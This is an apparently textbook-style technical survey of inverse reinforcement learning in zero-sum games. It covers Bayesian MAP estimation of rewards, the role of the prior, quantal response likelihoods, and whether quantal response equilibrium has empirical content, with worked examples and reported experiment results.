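Bayesian estimation produces a posterior over reward functions, and the reward function that maximizes it is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2018) is the journal version of this work.

### From minimax play to a quadratic programme

The likelihood rests on two assumptions. The players use minimax policies for the true reward, and if there are several minimax pairs, they pick one uniformly at random. When the pair is unique,

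$$p(\pi\mid r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ is the unique minimax pair for } r,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The observed play therefore accepts some rewards and rejects all others. Among the accepted ones, only the prior makes one more probable than another.

By Shapley's theorem, the observer can check whether a reward is acceptable by applying the minimax test for table games to the Q-values in each state. Let $P$ hold the probabilities of moving to each state after each joint action. With $B_\pi$ and $G_\pi$ as before, the Q-values are

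$$Q_\pi=D_\pi r,\qquad D_\pi=I+\gamma P(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi.$$

Write $B_{i,\pi_2}$ for the averaging matrix when the first player always chooses action $i$ and the second keeps to the observed policy, and $B_{\pi_1,j}$ for the reverse case. Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Maximizing a Gaussian density is the same as minimizing a squared distance from its mean, so the MAP estimate solves

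$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimize}\quad &\tfrac12(r-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)\\ \text{subject to}\quad &(B_{i,\pi_2}-B_\pi)\,D_\pi r\ \le\ 0\quad\text{for every action } i \text{ of the first player},\\ &(B_{\pi_1,j}-B_\pi)\,D_\pi r\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } j \text{ of the second player}.\end{aligned}$$

Each constraint line contains one inequality per state. The first line means that the first player could not have gained by choosing $i$ in that state, and the second means that the second player could not have lowered the first player's reward by choosing $j$. The problem is a convex quadratic programme with a single solution that standard software can find. The observer never has to solve a game, because the policies are already known and the inequalities are linear in $r$.

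If the reward depends only on the state, the constraints simplify to

$$(G_\pi-G_{i,\pi_2})(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}r\ge0,\qquad (G_\pi-G_{\pi_1,j})(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}r\le0,$$

where the $G$ matrices with subscripts $i$ and $j$ hold the transition probabilities after the same switches. This is Ng and Russell's single-player condition applied twice, with the sign reversed for the opponent.

### A solution for the running example

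The running example has one state and one round, so $D_\pi$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the observer guesses that the row player wins 1 when the two choices match and loses 1 when they differ. They treat the four payoffs as independent, each with a variance of 1. The programme is then to minimize

$$\tfrac12\big((a-1)^2+(b+1)^2+(c+1)^2+(d-1)^2\big)$$

over the tables that make both players indifferent. Those tables have the form $a=2k+m$, $b=c=-k+m$ and $d=k+m$. Substituting these and setting the derivatives to zero gives

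$$7k+m=5,\qquad k+4m=0,$$

so $k=20/27$ and $m=-5/27$. The estimated payoffs, rounded, are:

| | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first action | 1.30 | −0.93 |
| Row's second action | −0.93 | 0.56 |

In the guess, both kinds of match were worth the same. From the observed play, the observer correctly infers that matching on the first action is worth more. Other features of the estimate are wrong, including the value of the game. The estimated game has a value of about −0.04, so the observer would conclude that it slightly favours the column player, but in the real game the row player wins 0.2 on average.

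The prior alone determines the direction of the players' preferences. An observer who expected the row player to want different choices would start from the opposite prior mean and infer the same table with every sign reversed.

### The zero reward again

If the prior mean is a feasible reward, the programme returns it unchanged. A prior mean of zero therefore gives a reward of zero everywhere, whatever the players did.

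The likelihood as defined should have excluded the zero reward, under which the minimax pair is not unique. But the programme checks only that the observed pair is minimax, not that it is the only such pair. Lin and colleagues assume that the minimax pair is unique for all rewards of interest. Requiring uniqueness in the programme would not fix the zero-mean prior. In the running example, any positive $k$ makes the observed pair the only minimax pair, and a smaller $k$ always brings the table closer to zero, so there would be no best answer.

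A reward with more than one minimax pair has a continuum of them. If a player can guarantee the value of a game by choosing the first action 20% of the time, and also by choosing it 60% of the time, then any frequency in between also guarantees it. Lin and colleagues wrongly state that the pairs are countable, and give each a probability of $1/K(r)$, where $K(r)$ is a normalizing constant. A uniform choice from a continuum gives each particular pair a probability of zero, which the observer can't compare with the probability of 1 for a unique pair. The likelihood therefore works only if the minimax pair is assumed to be unique.

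How much it matters that a game can have several minimax strategies depends on the game. Games with randomly drawn payoffs almost always have only one, but games with simple rules often have more. For example, a footballer with two equally short routes to an open goal can choose between them with any probabilities. The problem is worse in general-sum games, because different equilibria can give the players different values. An extension of the method to such games has to deal with this.

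A more careful likelihood would remove the zero reward without any extra assumption. Suppose the observer knows each player's probability only to within a small margin. Tables near $k$ times the true one are then acceptable if their equilibrium stays within that margin. The closer $k$ is to zero, the less the payoffs can vary before the equilibrium moves outside it. This room for variation shrinks in proportion to $|k|$ in two directions, one for each player's probability, so the posterior should weight tables by $k^2$ as well as by the prior, which gives the zero table no weight. With a prior mean of zero and variances of 1, the posterior has two equally high peaks, near $k=0.54$ and $k=-0.54$. The first is the true game in smaller units and the second is its reversal, and the observer cannot learn more from the play.

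### Six priors for a football game

Since the prior has so much influence, Lin and colleagues tested several on the harder version of their football game. Each player can move in four directions on the four-by-five grid or stand still, and the player with the ball can also shoot. The chance of scoring falls from 1 at the goal squares to about 0 in the far corners. If both players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with a probability of 0.6 in the main experiment. The discount factor is 0.9.

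The observer wants to recover the goal squares and the chance of scoring from each position. Each of the 800 states has 30 joint actions, so there are 24,000 unknown rewards but only 8,800 inequalities to restrict them.

The six priors combine three means with two covariance matrices:

- The weak mean gives a player 0.8 points in every state in which that player has the ball.
- The median mean gives 1 point for having the ball in any of the four squares at the scoring end, and 0.5 for any shot.
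- The strong mean is the same, except that it gives the 1 point only in the two true goal squares.
- The weak covariance treats all rewards as independent.
- The strong covariance encodes two beliefs about the rules. The reward for a shot depends only on where the shooter stands, and within any one state all actions other than shooting earn the same reward.

Lin and colleagues measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error in the scoring probabilities over all squares and both players. They also tested whether the estimates were good enough to use in play. A newcomer replaced one of the players in games where the ball changed hands with a different probability. The newcomer computed minimax policies from the learned rewards, while the opponent used the true ones. The table gives the newcomer's share of wins in 10,000 rounds for each setting, excluding rounds without a winner.

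| Mean | Covariance | Error in scoring probabilities | Wins, exchange probability 0.4 | Wins, exchange probability 1 | Wins, exchange probability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.4535 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | Weak | 0.2169 | 37.6% | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong | Weak | 0.2058 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 49.3% |
| Weak | Strong | 0.0671 | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Median | Strong | 0.0387 | 49.7% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
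| Strong | Strong | 0.0259 | 49.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| True rewards | | 0 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Random play | | | 22.8% | 19.2% | 22.9% |

All three priors with the strong covariance produced a newcomer who played about as well as one who knew the true rewards. The differences in play among the three could be due to chance, even though their errors in the scoring probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. With the weak covariance, even the best mean gave an error three times as large as the worst mean did with the strong covariance.

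The weak mean with the weak covariance did worse than random play, probably because this prior rewards possession instead of scoring. At 0.8 points a round and a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the ball forever is worth 8 points, so a player who believes in these rewards has little reason to go near the goal. The strong mean with the weak covariance did well only when the ball never changed hands. In that game, a player who knows where the goal is can walk there, so wrong beliefs about shooting don't matter.

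Without the strong covariance, the observed play did little to improve the estimates. The weak mean is 0.8 for every shot, which alone gives an error of nearly 0.5, and the play reduced this only to 0.45. The other two means are 0.5, which gives an error of about 0.31, and the play reduced this to between 0.2 and 0.22. With the strong covariance, the same play reduced all three errors to below 0.07.

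### Why the covariance mattered more than the mean

A shot from a given square appears in 100 entries of the reward function, because the opponent may be in any of 20 squares and take any of five actions. Under the weak covariance these entries are separate unknowns, so if the play shows that one is too high, the programme can lower it and leave the other 99 at their prior values. Under the strong covariance the entries move together, so evidence from one opponent position corrects all 100 estimates. The two beliefs about the rules reduce the 24,000 unknowns to at most 840, made up of 20 scoring probabilities for each player and one further reward for each state.

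In the quadratic objective, raising all 100 entries by $t$ from the mean adds about $50t^2$ under the weak covariance, but only about $t^2/2$ under the strong one. The programme can thus correct a bad mean with little penalty, as long as the correction follows the pattern. A perfectly correlated covariance matrix has no inverse, so Lin and colleagues add 0.0001 to its diagonal, which makes the penalty for deviating from the pattern 10,000 times as large as it is under the weak covariance.

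The running example shows the same thing on a small scale. Suppose the observer believes that the payoffs $b$, $c$ and $d$ all have the same size, with $d=t$ and $b=c=-t$. Only $a$ and $t$ are then unknown, and the condition for equilibrium becomes $a=2t$. If the prior has means $a_0$ and $t_0$ and variances of 1, the MAP estimate is

$$t=\frac{2a_0+t_0}{5},\qquad a=2t.$$

With the earlier guess of 1 for both, the payoffs are 1.2, −0.6, −0.6 and 0.6, which is the true table multiplied by 0.6. Any other guess for which $2a_0+t_0$ is positive also gives a positive multiple of the true table. The mean now determines only the scale and the sign.

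Structure is especially useful when the rules change. In a game with many states, an observer can add any number $f(s)$ to the value of each state without affecting the observed equilibrium, by changing the rewards to

$$r(s,a)+f(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)f(s').$$

Every Q-value in state $s$ then rises by $f(s)$, so the players' choices stay the same. But the last term contains the old transition probabilities, so if the ball starts to change hands more or less often, the added terms no longer cancel and the two reward functions can lead to different play. The strong covariance makes most of these additions improbable, because they would give different rewards to different moves in the same state.

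The strong covariance was based on true beliefs about the rules of the simulation, and none of the six priors combined a confident covariance with false ones. The experiment shows that correct structure can make up for a poor guess about the rewards, but it doesn't measure how much harm incorrect structure would do.

### What the players' choices contributed

With the strong covariance, the observed play did supply information the prior lacked. Under the median mean prior, all four squares at each end are possible goals, but the estimate identified the two real ones.

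How much could be inferred about the rewards depended on which actions the players had reason to use. When Lin and colleagues lowered the probability that the ball changes hands, their estimates of the scoring probabilities got worse. At a probability of 0.2, a player can dribble to the goal with at least a 41% chance of keeping the ball, so no one takes a shot with a 10% or 30% chance of scoring. One can then infer from the play only that these shots are not worth taking, and the prior determines the rest of the estimate.

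In the companion comparison with the single-player method, Lin and colleagues also tested the two methods' estimates in direct play. One player computed minimax policies from the rewards recovered by the single-player method, the other from those recovered by the multi-player method, and each believed its own rewards to be true. They played 5,000 rounds in each setting, always with the strong covariance. The player with the multi-player rewards won every decisive round under the weak and strong means, and between 62% and 77% under the median mean. The single-player estimates did worse with the strong mean than with the median one, so a more accurate guess did not reliably improve their results.

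The multi-player method uses more evidence, because the opponent's choices also constrain the reward function. The single-player programme contains only the first player's inequalities, and its averaged rewards become inaccurate once the opponent's policy changes.

### Observing actions instead of policies

The programme needs exact policies, but an observer normally sees only actions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the observer watches long enough to calculate the policies from the action frequencies. Under the all-or-nothing likelihood, however, even a small remaining error can rule out the true payoff table. Suppose that in 100 rounds of the running example, the row player uses the first action 41 times and the column player uses it 38 times. If the column player's policy is taken to be 38%, the true payoffs give the row player 0.14 from the first action and 0.24 from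 the second. Mixing the two is then not a best response, so the true table has a likelihood of zero. The programme will still return an answer, because some other table fits the frequencies exactly.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the policies should be treated as unobserved quantities that link the rewards to the actions. The likelihood is then the probability of the recorded actions under the minimax policies for each candidate reward. The observer no longer needs exact frequencies, but must compute those policies for every candidate and so can no longer use the convenient linear inequalities. The model also assumes that players never make mistakes. If the minimax policy for some reward never uses an action, a single use of that action rules the reward out, however well it explains the rest of the record.

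### Players who hide their aims

The method also assumes that players reveal their aims by pursuing them. In the model of Lin and colleagues, both players know each other's rewards, so neither can gain by misleading the other. But a player can gain by misleading an opponent who is still trying to work out the rewards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who breaks into a computer network and a defender who doesn't know what the attacker is after. The attacker may be a thief who wants payment details or a saboteur who wants the computer that controls physical machinery. The defender has to learn which it is while defending the network, and the attacker knows this.

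They model the situation as a zero-sum stochastic game with a hidden parameter $\theta$, the attacker's intent. Chance draws $\theta$ from a distribution $b$ that both players know, and only the attacker sees the result. Both players then see every state and action but no rewards. Someone who knew the attacker's policy $\pi_A$ could update their belief about the intent after each action $a$ by Bayes' rule:

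$$b'(\theta)=\frac{\pi_A(a\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi_A(a\mid s,\theta')\,b(\theta')}.$$

Here the attacker controls the likelihood. Suppose a thief and a saboteur are equally probable, and that a thief would attack the database 90% of the time and a saboteur 30%. After an attack on the database, the probability of a thief rises to 75%. If the saboteur also attacked the database 90% of the time, the probability would stay at 50%, but the saboteur would spend more time on a target of little use to it. In equilibrium the attacker weighs that loss against the benefit of keeping the defender uncertain.

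The defender can't use the formula, because it requires the attacker's policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore construct a second game, the dual game, in which the attacker chooses the intent and receives a bonus that depends on it. Instead of a belief, the defender keeps one number for each possible intent and updates these numbers from the attacker's latest action and the new state. The numbers in effect limit what an attacker with each intent can earn, so the defender can play well without first deciding which intent the attacker has. The defender's equilibrium policy in the dual game is also an equilibrium policy in the original game. Because beliefs and bonuses vary continuously, the algorithm approximates the values of both games from a finite set of points and solves a linear programme at each point.

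Zhang and colleagues tested this on randomly generated attack graphs with six to ten nodes. Each node is a condition the attacker can bring about, and each edge is an exploit that leads from one condition to another with some probability of success. In each round, the attacker chooses exploits to attempt and the defender chooses exploits to block. The largest graphs had 64 states and 676 actions for each player. The attacker earned less on average against this defender than against one whose strategy came from existing multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deception can't last, because the attacker must eventually pursue the real target, which reveals it.

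They argue that learning from past equilibrium play is useful only if the goals stay the same afterwards, which is a poor assumption about attackers. But their defender starts with a finite list of possible intents and knows the reward function for each. It has to identify the true one, whereas Lin and colleagues' observer has to estimate thousands of unknown numbers.

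## Likelihoods that allow for mistakes

Under the minimax likelihood, a single mistake can rule out the true payoffs, so a likelihood for records of real play has to give every action a nonzero probability. The standard model that does this is the quantal response equilibrium, from McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). In this equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones without always choosing the best, and each player expects the others to do the same.

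### Quantal response equilibrium

In the most common version, the logit version, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected payoff. For a zero-sum table $A$ and strategies $p$ and $q$,

$$p_a=\frac{e^{\eta (Aq)_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\eta (Aq)_{a'}}},\qquad q_b=\frac{e^{-\eta (A^{\top}p)_b}}{\sum_{b'}e^{-\eta (A^{\top}p)_{b'}}}.$$

The rationality parameter $\eta$ measures how strongly players favour better actions. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. If the row player of the running example also has the third action, which always gives a payoff of −3, they use it in about 2% of rounds when $\eta=1$ and about one round in 30,000 when $\eta=3$. Under this likelihood, a mistake is evidence against the true payoffs but does not rule them out.

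Each strategy depends on the other, so an equilibrium is a pair that satisfies both sets of equations at once, a fixed point. Return to the running example with two actions each, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of the first actions. The row player's first action earns $5q-2$ more than the second, and the column player's first action earns $2-5p$ more than the second. The equations become

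$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta(5q-2),\qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q}=\eta(2-5p).$$

For $\eta=1$ the solution is $p\approx0.489$ and $q\approx0.391$. Repeatedly substituting a guess into the two equations does not find it, because near the solution each round multiplies the error by about 1.5. There is exactly one solution, since $p$ rises with $q$ in the first equation and $q$ falls as $p$ rises in the second, and bisection finds it quickly. At the solution, the row player earns 0.173 with one action and 0.218 with the other, so uses them almost equally often. The column player loses 0.466 with the first action and 0.023 with the second, so clearly prefers the second.

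Liao and colleagues reach the same equations by giving minimax players a bonus for randomising. The players solve

$$\max_p\min_q\ p^{\top}Aq+\frac{1}{\eta}H(p)-\frac{1}{\eta}H(q),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a strategy. Researchers call this an entropy-regularised game. The bonus guarantees a unique equilibrium, which removes the trouble that several minimax pairs caused for the earlier likelihood.

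If the row player used action $a$ in $n_a$ rounds and the column player used action $b$ in $k_b$ rounds, the log-likelihood is

$$\log L(A,\eta)=\sum_a n_a\log p_a(A,\eta)+\sum_b k_b\log q_b(A,\eta).$$

To maximise the likelihood directly, the observer must solve the fixed-point equations for every candidate payoff table. Some learning methods do this and differentiate through the solver, but zero-sum games allow a shortcut.

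### Payoffs from log-odds

In the forward problem, the equations are hard because $p$ and $q$ are both unknown. An observer who has watched long enough knows both, and then the log-odds equations are linear in the payoffs. Liao and colleagues write each payoff as $A(a,b)=\phi(a,b)^{\top}\theta$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ known features of the joint action and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. Comparing every action with the player's first one gives

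$$\sum_b q_b\big(\phi(a,b)-\phi(1,b)\big)^{\top}\theta=\frac1\eta\log\frac{p_a}{p_1},\qquad \sum_a p_a\big(\phi(a,b)-\phi(a,1)\big)^{\top}\theta=-\frac1\eta\log\frac{q_b}{q_1}.$$

If the row player has $m$ actions and the column player has $n$, there are $m+n-2$ equations. Together they form the system $X\theta=y/\eta$, where $y$ contains the log-odds, with the sign reversed for the column player. Liao and colleagues prove that the play determines $\theta$ if and only if $X$ has rank $d$, so an observer can never recover more than $m+n-2$ parameters. A feature that adds the same amount to every payoff violates this condition, because it cancels out of every difference and leaves a column of zeros in $X$.

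The running example allows two parameters. Suppose the observer knows that the table has the form $a$ in the top left corner, $-t$ in the two mixed corners and $t$ in the bottom right. The equations, for $\eta=1$ and the equilibrium above, are

$$0.391a-0.827t=-0.045,\qquad -0.489a+0.534t=-0.443,$$

and their only solution is $a=2$, $t=1$, the true table. Had the players used exact Nash strategies, both equations would have reduced to $a=2t$.

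To estimate $\theta$, the observer replaces $p$ and $q$ with the frequencies in the record, then fits the equations by least squares. If the players use their first actions 49 and 39 times in 100 rounds, the estimates are 1.96 and 0.97. But the row player could easily have used its first action 54 times by chance, and then the estimates would be 1.03 and 0.29. A hundred rounds are far too few here because the two equations are nearly multiples of each other.

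Liao and colleagues show that after $N$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared error summed over the whole payoff table is at most of order

$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the error, and doubling the number of actions requires roughly four times as many rounds for the same error. The bound omits a factor that grows as the rarest action gets rarer, because a small error in a small probability produces a large error in its logarithm. If an action never occurs in the record, its log-odds are minus infinity and the second step fails, but the full likelihood doesn't have this problem.

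### Scale, sign and free payoff tables

For Nash players, the running example could be any multiple of the true table, including a negative one. Suppose the observer knows the table up to an unknown factor $k$. Under quantal response, the row player's equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta k(5q-2).$$

In the equilibrium above, both the log-odds and $5q-2$ are −0.045, so $\eta k=1$. The observer learns the product of the scale $k$ and the rationality parameter $\eta$, and also the sign of $k$, since $\eta$ is positive.

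Reversing the payoffs swaps the two players' frequencies, to 0.391 for the row player and 0.489 for the column player. If the row player uses their first action 49 times in 100 rounds and the column player 39 times, the true table is about 54 times as likely as its reversal. The observer can tell the two tables apart only because the players make mistakes, so more rational players make this harder. At $\eta=10$ the frequencies are 0.409 and 0.393, and the observer needs roughly 40 times as many rounds for equally strong evidence.

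All this depends on knowing the shape of the table. If all four payoffs are unknown, two equations again leave two free dimensions. One is a constant shift. The other changes what the players want, as this table shows:

| | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first action | −1.11 | 1.00 |
| Row's second action | 1.98 | −0.91 |

Here the row player wants the two choices to differ, the opposite of the true game, yet with $\eta=1$ the equilibrium is again 0.489 and 0.391. When each player has ten actions, a free table has 100 entries and must satisfy 18 equations, which leaves 82 dimensions, as many as under Nash equilibrium. But the feasible set lies elsewhere and no longer contains the zero table, because players with nothing at stake would use all their actions equally often.

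### Confidence sets and games with many states

When the rank condition fails, least squares can be misleading. Random errors in the frequencies usually give the estimated $X$ full rank even if the true one lacks it, so the calculation returns a single answer that the play does not support. Liao and colleagues instead keep every $\theta$ of limited size for which

$$\Big\|\hat X\theta-\frac{\hat y}{\eta}\Big\|^2\le\kappa_N,$$

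with a tolerance $\kappa_N$ that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. With high probability this confidence set contains all the feasible parameters, and its distance from the feasible set shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

In a game with many states, the same equations hold in each state, with Q-values in place of payoffs. Liao and colleagues consider games of $H$ steps and work backwards from the last. Once they have the Q-values at step $h$ and the values at the next step, the rewards follow from

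$$r_h(s,a,b)=Q_h(s,a,b)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big(V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a,b\big).$$

The values $V$ include the bonuses for randomising, and the observer estimates the transition probabilities from the same record. An ambiguity at a late step spreads to earlier steps, so the rewards at step $h$ are unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later step. Uniqueness also requires that the features exclude the additions $f(s)$ discussed earlier.

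The basic version needs recorded games in which the players visit every state often at every step. A second version assumes that the players' policies are logit functions of a few known features and fits them by maximum likelihood. Data from frequently visited states then helps to estimate the policies in rare ones, but the guarantee covers only the average error over the states the players visit, instead of the largest error anywhere. In both versions, the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded games.

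Liao and colleagues tested the method on simulated players with a known $\eta$ of 0.5. In the first game, one player had four actions, the other had six, and two parameters were unknown. The errors fell at about the predicted rate as the number of rounds grew from 1,000 to a million. In the second game, which had six actions per player and six parameters, the rank condition failed. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true payoffs, but the equilibrium computed from them converged to the true equilibrium.

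The multi-state test had four states, six steps and five actions for each player. As the sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000, the error in the equilibrium fell from 0.0071 to 0.0024, close to what a square-root rate implies. The error in the rewards fell only from 2.46 to 1.44, whereas the same rate would have reduced it to 0.78. The recovered rewards therefore reproduced the observed play much better than they matched the true rewards, and only the true rewards are reliable when the rules change.

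### An unknown rationality parameter

Liao and colleagues assume that the observer knows $\eta$, but an observer of real players doesn't know it. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) drops this assumption and uses the temperature $\tau=1/\eta$, so the equations become $X\theta=\tau y$. These equations still hold if $\theta$ and $\tau$ are both doubled, so the observer can't tell a careful player in a low-stakes game from a careless one in a high-stakes game.

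To separate the parameter vector $\theta$ from the temperature $\tau$, Virk and colleagues assume that the observer knows the vector's length, $\|\theta\|=C$. They prove that $\theta$ and $\tau$ are then unique exactly when $X$ has full column rank and the players do not choose all their actions equally often. The estimator solves the least-squares problem for the ratio $\theta/\tau$, divides $C$ by the length of this ratio to get $\tau$, and multiplies the ratio by $\tau$ to get $\theta$. The errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

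In their main comparison, the players had ten actions each, there were five parameters with a vector length of 1, and the true temperature was 2. After 10,000 rounds the average errors in $\theta$ were:

| Method | Temperature | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | Estimated | 0.124 |
| Liao and colleagues | Assumed to be 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Liao and colleagues | Assumed to be 1 | 0.503 |
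| Liao and colleagues | Assumed to be 4 | 1.045 |

The errors are large because assuming half the true temperature halves every estimated payoff, which produces an error of 0.5 for a vector of length 1. The new method does slightly better than the one with the correct temperature because it is given the true length of $\theta$, which is just as useful as knowing the temperature.

The normalisation therefore replaces one unknown with another. If the observer assumes a length three times too large, the estimated temperature will also be three times too large. But the direction of $\theta$, meaning the relative importance of the features, does not depend on the assumed length. In simulations, the error in direction stayed low for assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times the true one. The observer needs only the ratio $\theta/\tau$ to predict play in the same game. The scale matters for comparing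 the stakes in two games, or for deciding whether a player became more careful or had more to lose.

### Players who answer the last move

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues use the logit formula differently, partly because quantal response equilibria are hard to compute in general-sum games. In their logit best response model, each player reacts to the other's last action, whereas a player in a quantal response equilibrium reacts to the other's probabilities. The likelihood comes from the long-run frequencies of this process. In the running example with a rationality parameter of 1, these frequencies are 0.504 and 0.461 instead of 0.489 and 0.391, so the choice of model changes the payoffs an observer would infer.

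Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compare this estimator, LBR-ML, with two based on correlated equilibrium. The older one, ICE, looks for payoffs that make the observed frequencies close to a correlated equilibrium. Their own, CE-ML, uses the fact that in two-by-two games where neither player has a dominated action, the correlated equilibria are mixtures of at most five known distributions. It fits the payoff weights and the mixture together by maximum likelihood. The table gives the average error in the weights for simulated games of chicken and for a junction in a traffic simulator, where two drivers decide whether to wait or go.

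| Method | Chicken, 500 rounds | Chicken, 1,000 rounds | Chicken, 2,000 rounds | Traffic, 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| CE-ML | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| LBR-ML | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.131 | 0.043 |

The simulated players followed a correlated equilibrium, which suits CE-ML, but the results for the game of chicken are still weak. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, so guessing 0.5 for every weight would give an average error of 0.15.

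The jump to 0.433 looks like the scale problem again. The LBR-ML likelihood depends only on each player's weights multiplied by that player's rationality parameter, and its constraints do not fix the size of the weights. Between 500 and 1,000 rounds, the fitted rationality parameters rose from 0.5 to 2. If the fitted weights were a quarter of the true ones to compensate, that alone would cause an error of 0.375. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute the jump to sampling noise, which more deterministic play amplifies.

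When a signal gave drivers private recommendations, CE-ML predicted 86.4% of actions correctly and ICE 41.8%. Without a signal, the correlated-equilibrium methods no longer fitted well. LBR-ML predicted 72.6% of actions correctly whether its rationality parameters were fixed at 1 or estimated, though its predicted joint-action frequencies were more accurate when they were estimated. LBR-ML can't describe drivers who coordinate through a traffic light, because the two players' actions are statistically independent in its long-run distribution.

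### Can quantal response fit anything?

The logit formula is one of many models of mistakes. The general model adds a random shock with mean zero to each action's expected payoff, and the player picks the action with the highest total. The shock may represent a miscalculation or a motive that the payoffs leave out. If the shocks are drawn independently from the extreme value distribution, the model produces the logit formula.

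*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that without a specific choice of distribution for the shocks, the model can fit any play of a single game in which every action has some probability. This remains true if the shocks must be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action.

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a simple example in which random payoff shocks that average zero make a player usually choose the worse option. The player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 2. The better option has no shock, and the worse one has a shock of 2 with probability 90% and of −18 otherwise. The player then chooses the worse option 90% of the time. Changing the probability, and adjusting the negative shock to keep the average at zero, can produce any other frequency.

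The result is more damaging for inverse learning than for experiments, where the researcher sets the payoffs. If every game is compatible with every pattern of play, no pattern can favour one game over another. Haile and colleagues conclude that play in a single game then contains no information about unknown payoffs. In the running example, the observer could infer the sign and scale from the log-odds only because the logit formula specified how mistakes depend on payoffs.

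Haile and colleagues object to treating a good fit as evidence for quantal response equilibrium, but they do not regard their result as a refutation of it. The logit version can fail when the payoffs are known and there is a single rationality parameter. In the running example, its predictions form a curve that starts at equal frequencies, passes through frequencies of 0.5 and 0.4 when $\eta$ is about 0.81, and ends at the Nash equilibrium. A long record with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.6 would refute the logit version.

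Goeree and colleagues respond by restricting behaviour directly instead of restricting the shocks. Their regular quantal response equilibrium requires that every action has a positive probability, that probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, that an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises, and that better actions are more likely than worse ones. Only a sixth of the possible pairs of frequencies satisfy these conditions in one of their matching pennies games, and 9% do in the running example. Logit players with separate rationality parameters can produce every permitted pair in Goeree and colleagues' game, so the regular version allows no additional pairs there.

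An observer who doesn't know the payoffs can infer much less from these axioms than from the logit formula. Frequencies of 0.489 and 0.391 imply only that each player's second action was better on average. The equations for the payoffs become inequalities, and zero-sum tables of any size satisfy them. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues also avoid a specific formula by predicting a set of outcomes instead of a single one.

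Haile and colleagues find it most promising to change the game and assume that the distribution of the shocks stays the same. They rank a player's actions by how much each one's expected payoff improved relative to the player's average. Under the model, the player must then choose the top k actions, taken together, at least as often as before, for every k. Observing related games in this way tests the model and supplies the evidence about payoffs that a single game lacks.

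### How well the model describes people

Quantal response equilibrium correctly predicts an effect of payoffs on play that Nash equilibrium misses. Suppose an experimenter raises one of the row player's payoffs in a matching pennies game and leaves the column player's payoffs alone. In a Nash equilibrium, the row player's probabilities make the column player indifferent, so they depend only on the column player's payoffs and should stay the same. In the laboratory experiments that Goeree and colleagues cite, row players choose the action with the raised payoff more often, as regular quantal response equilibrium predicts. An observer who assumed Nash play would wrongly infer that the column player's payoffs had changed.

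It is less clear whether one distribution of mistakes holds across games. In the traveller's dilemma, where two players claim compensation and the lower claim earns a bonus, Haile and colleagues report that a single distribution accounts for how people respond to changes in the rules. They also cite a formal test that rejects a fixed distribution in auctions, and a comparison of several games in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly. Other studies found that the best-fitting distribution varies with the size of the payoffs or changes as players gain experience. A rationality parameter estimated in one game may therefore be wrong for another.

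Differences between people explain some of the failures. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tests quantal response on data from a series of matching pennies games, without assuming a particular distribution of mistakes. The test rejects quantal response for the pooled data but does not reject it for more than half of the individual players. Pooling can cause a false rejection because a mixture of logit players with different rationality parameters does not follow the logit formula.

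Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, also allow people to value money differently. They show that if a player's attitude to money and distribution of mistakes stay the same while the monetary payoffs vary enough across games, the choices determine the distribution of mistakes and can also be used to test quantal response equilibrium. In simulations where players did follow quantal response equilibrium, a test with wrong assumptions about attitudes to money or the distribution of mistakes could reject it more than 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

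They then ran a matching pennies experiment. The test rejected quantal response for 70% of participants under the usual restrictive assumptions and for 30% under the flexible version. The flexible version also better predicted choices in games not used to fit it. The data strongly rejected the logit formula. People made more very small and very large errors than it predicts, and fewer moderate ones. Participants also tended to choose whichever action appeared at the top of the screen.

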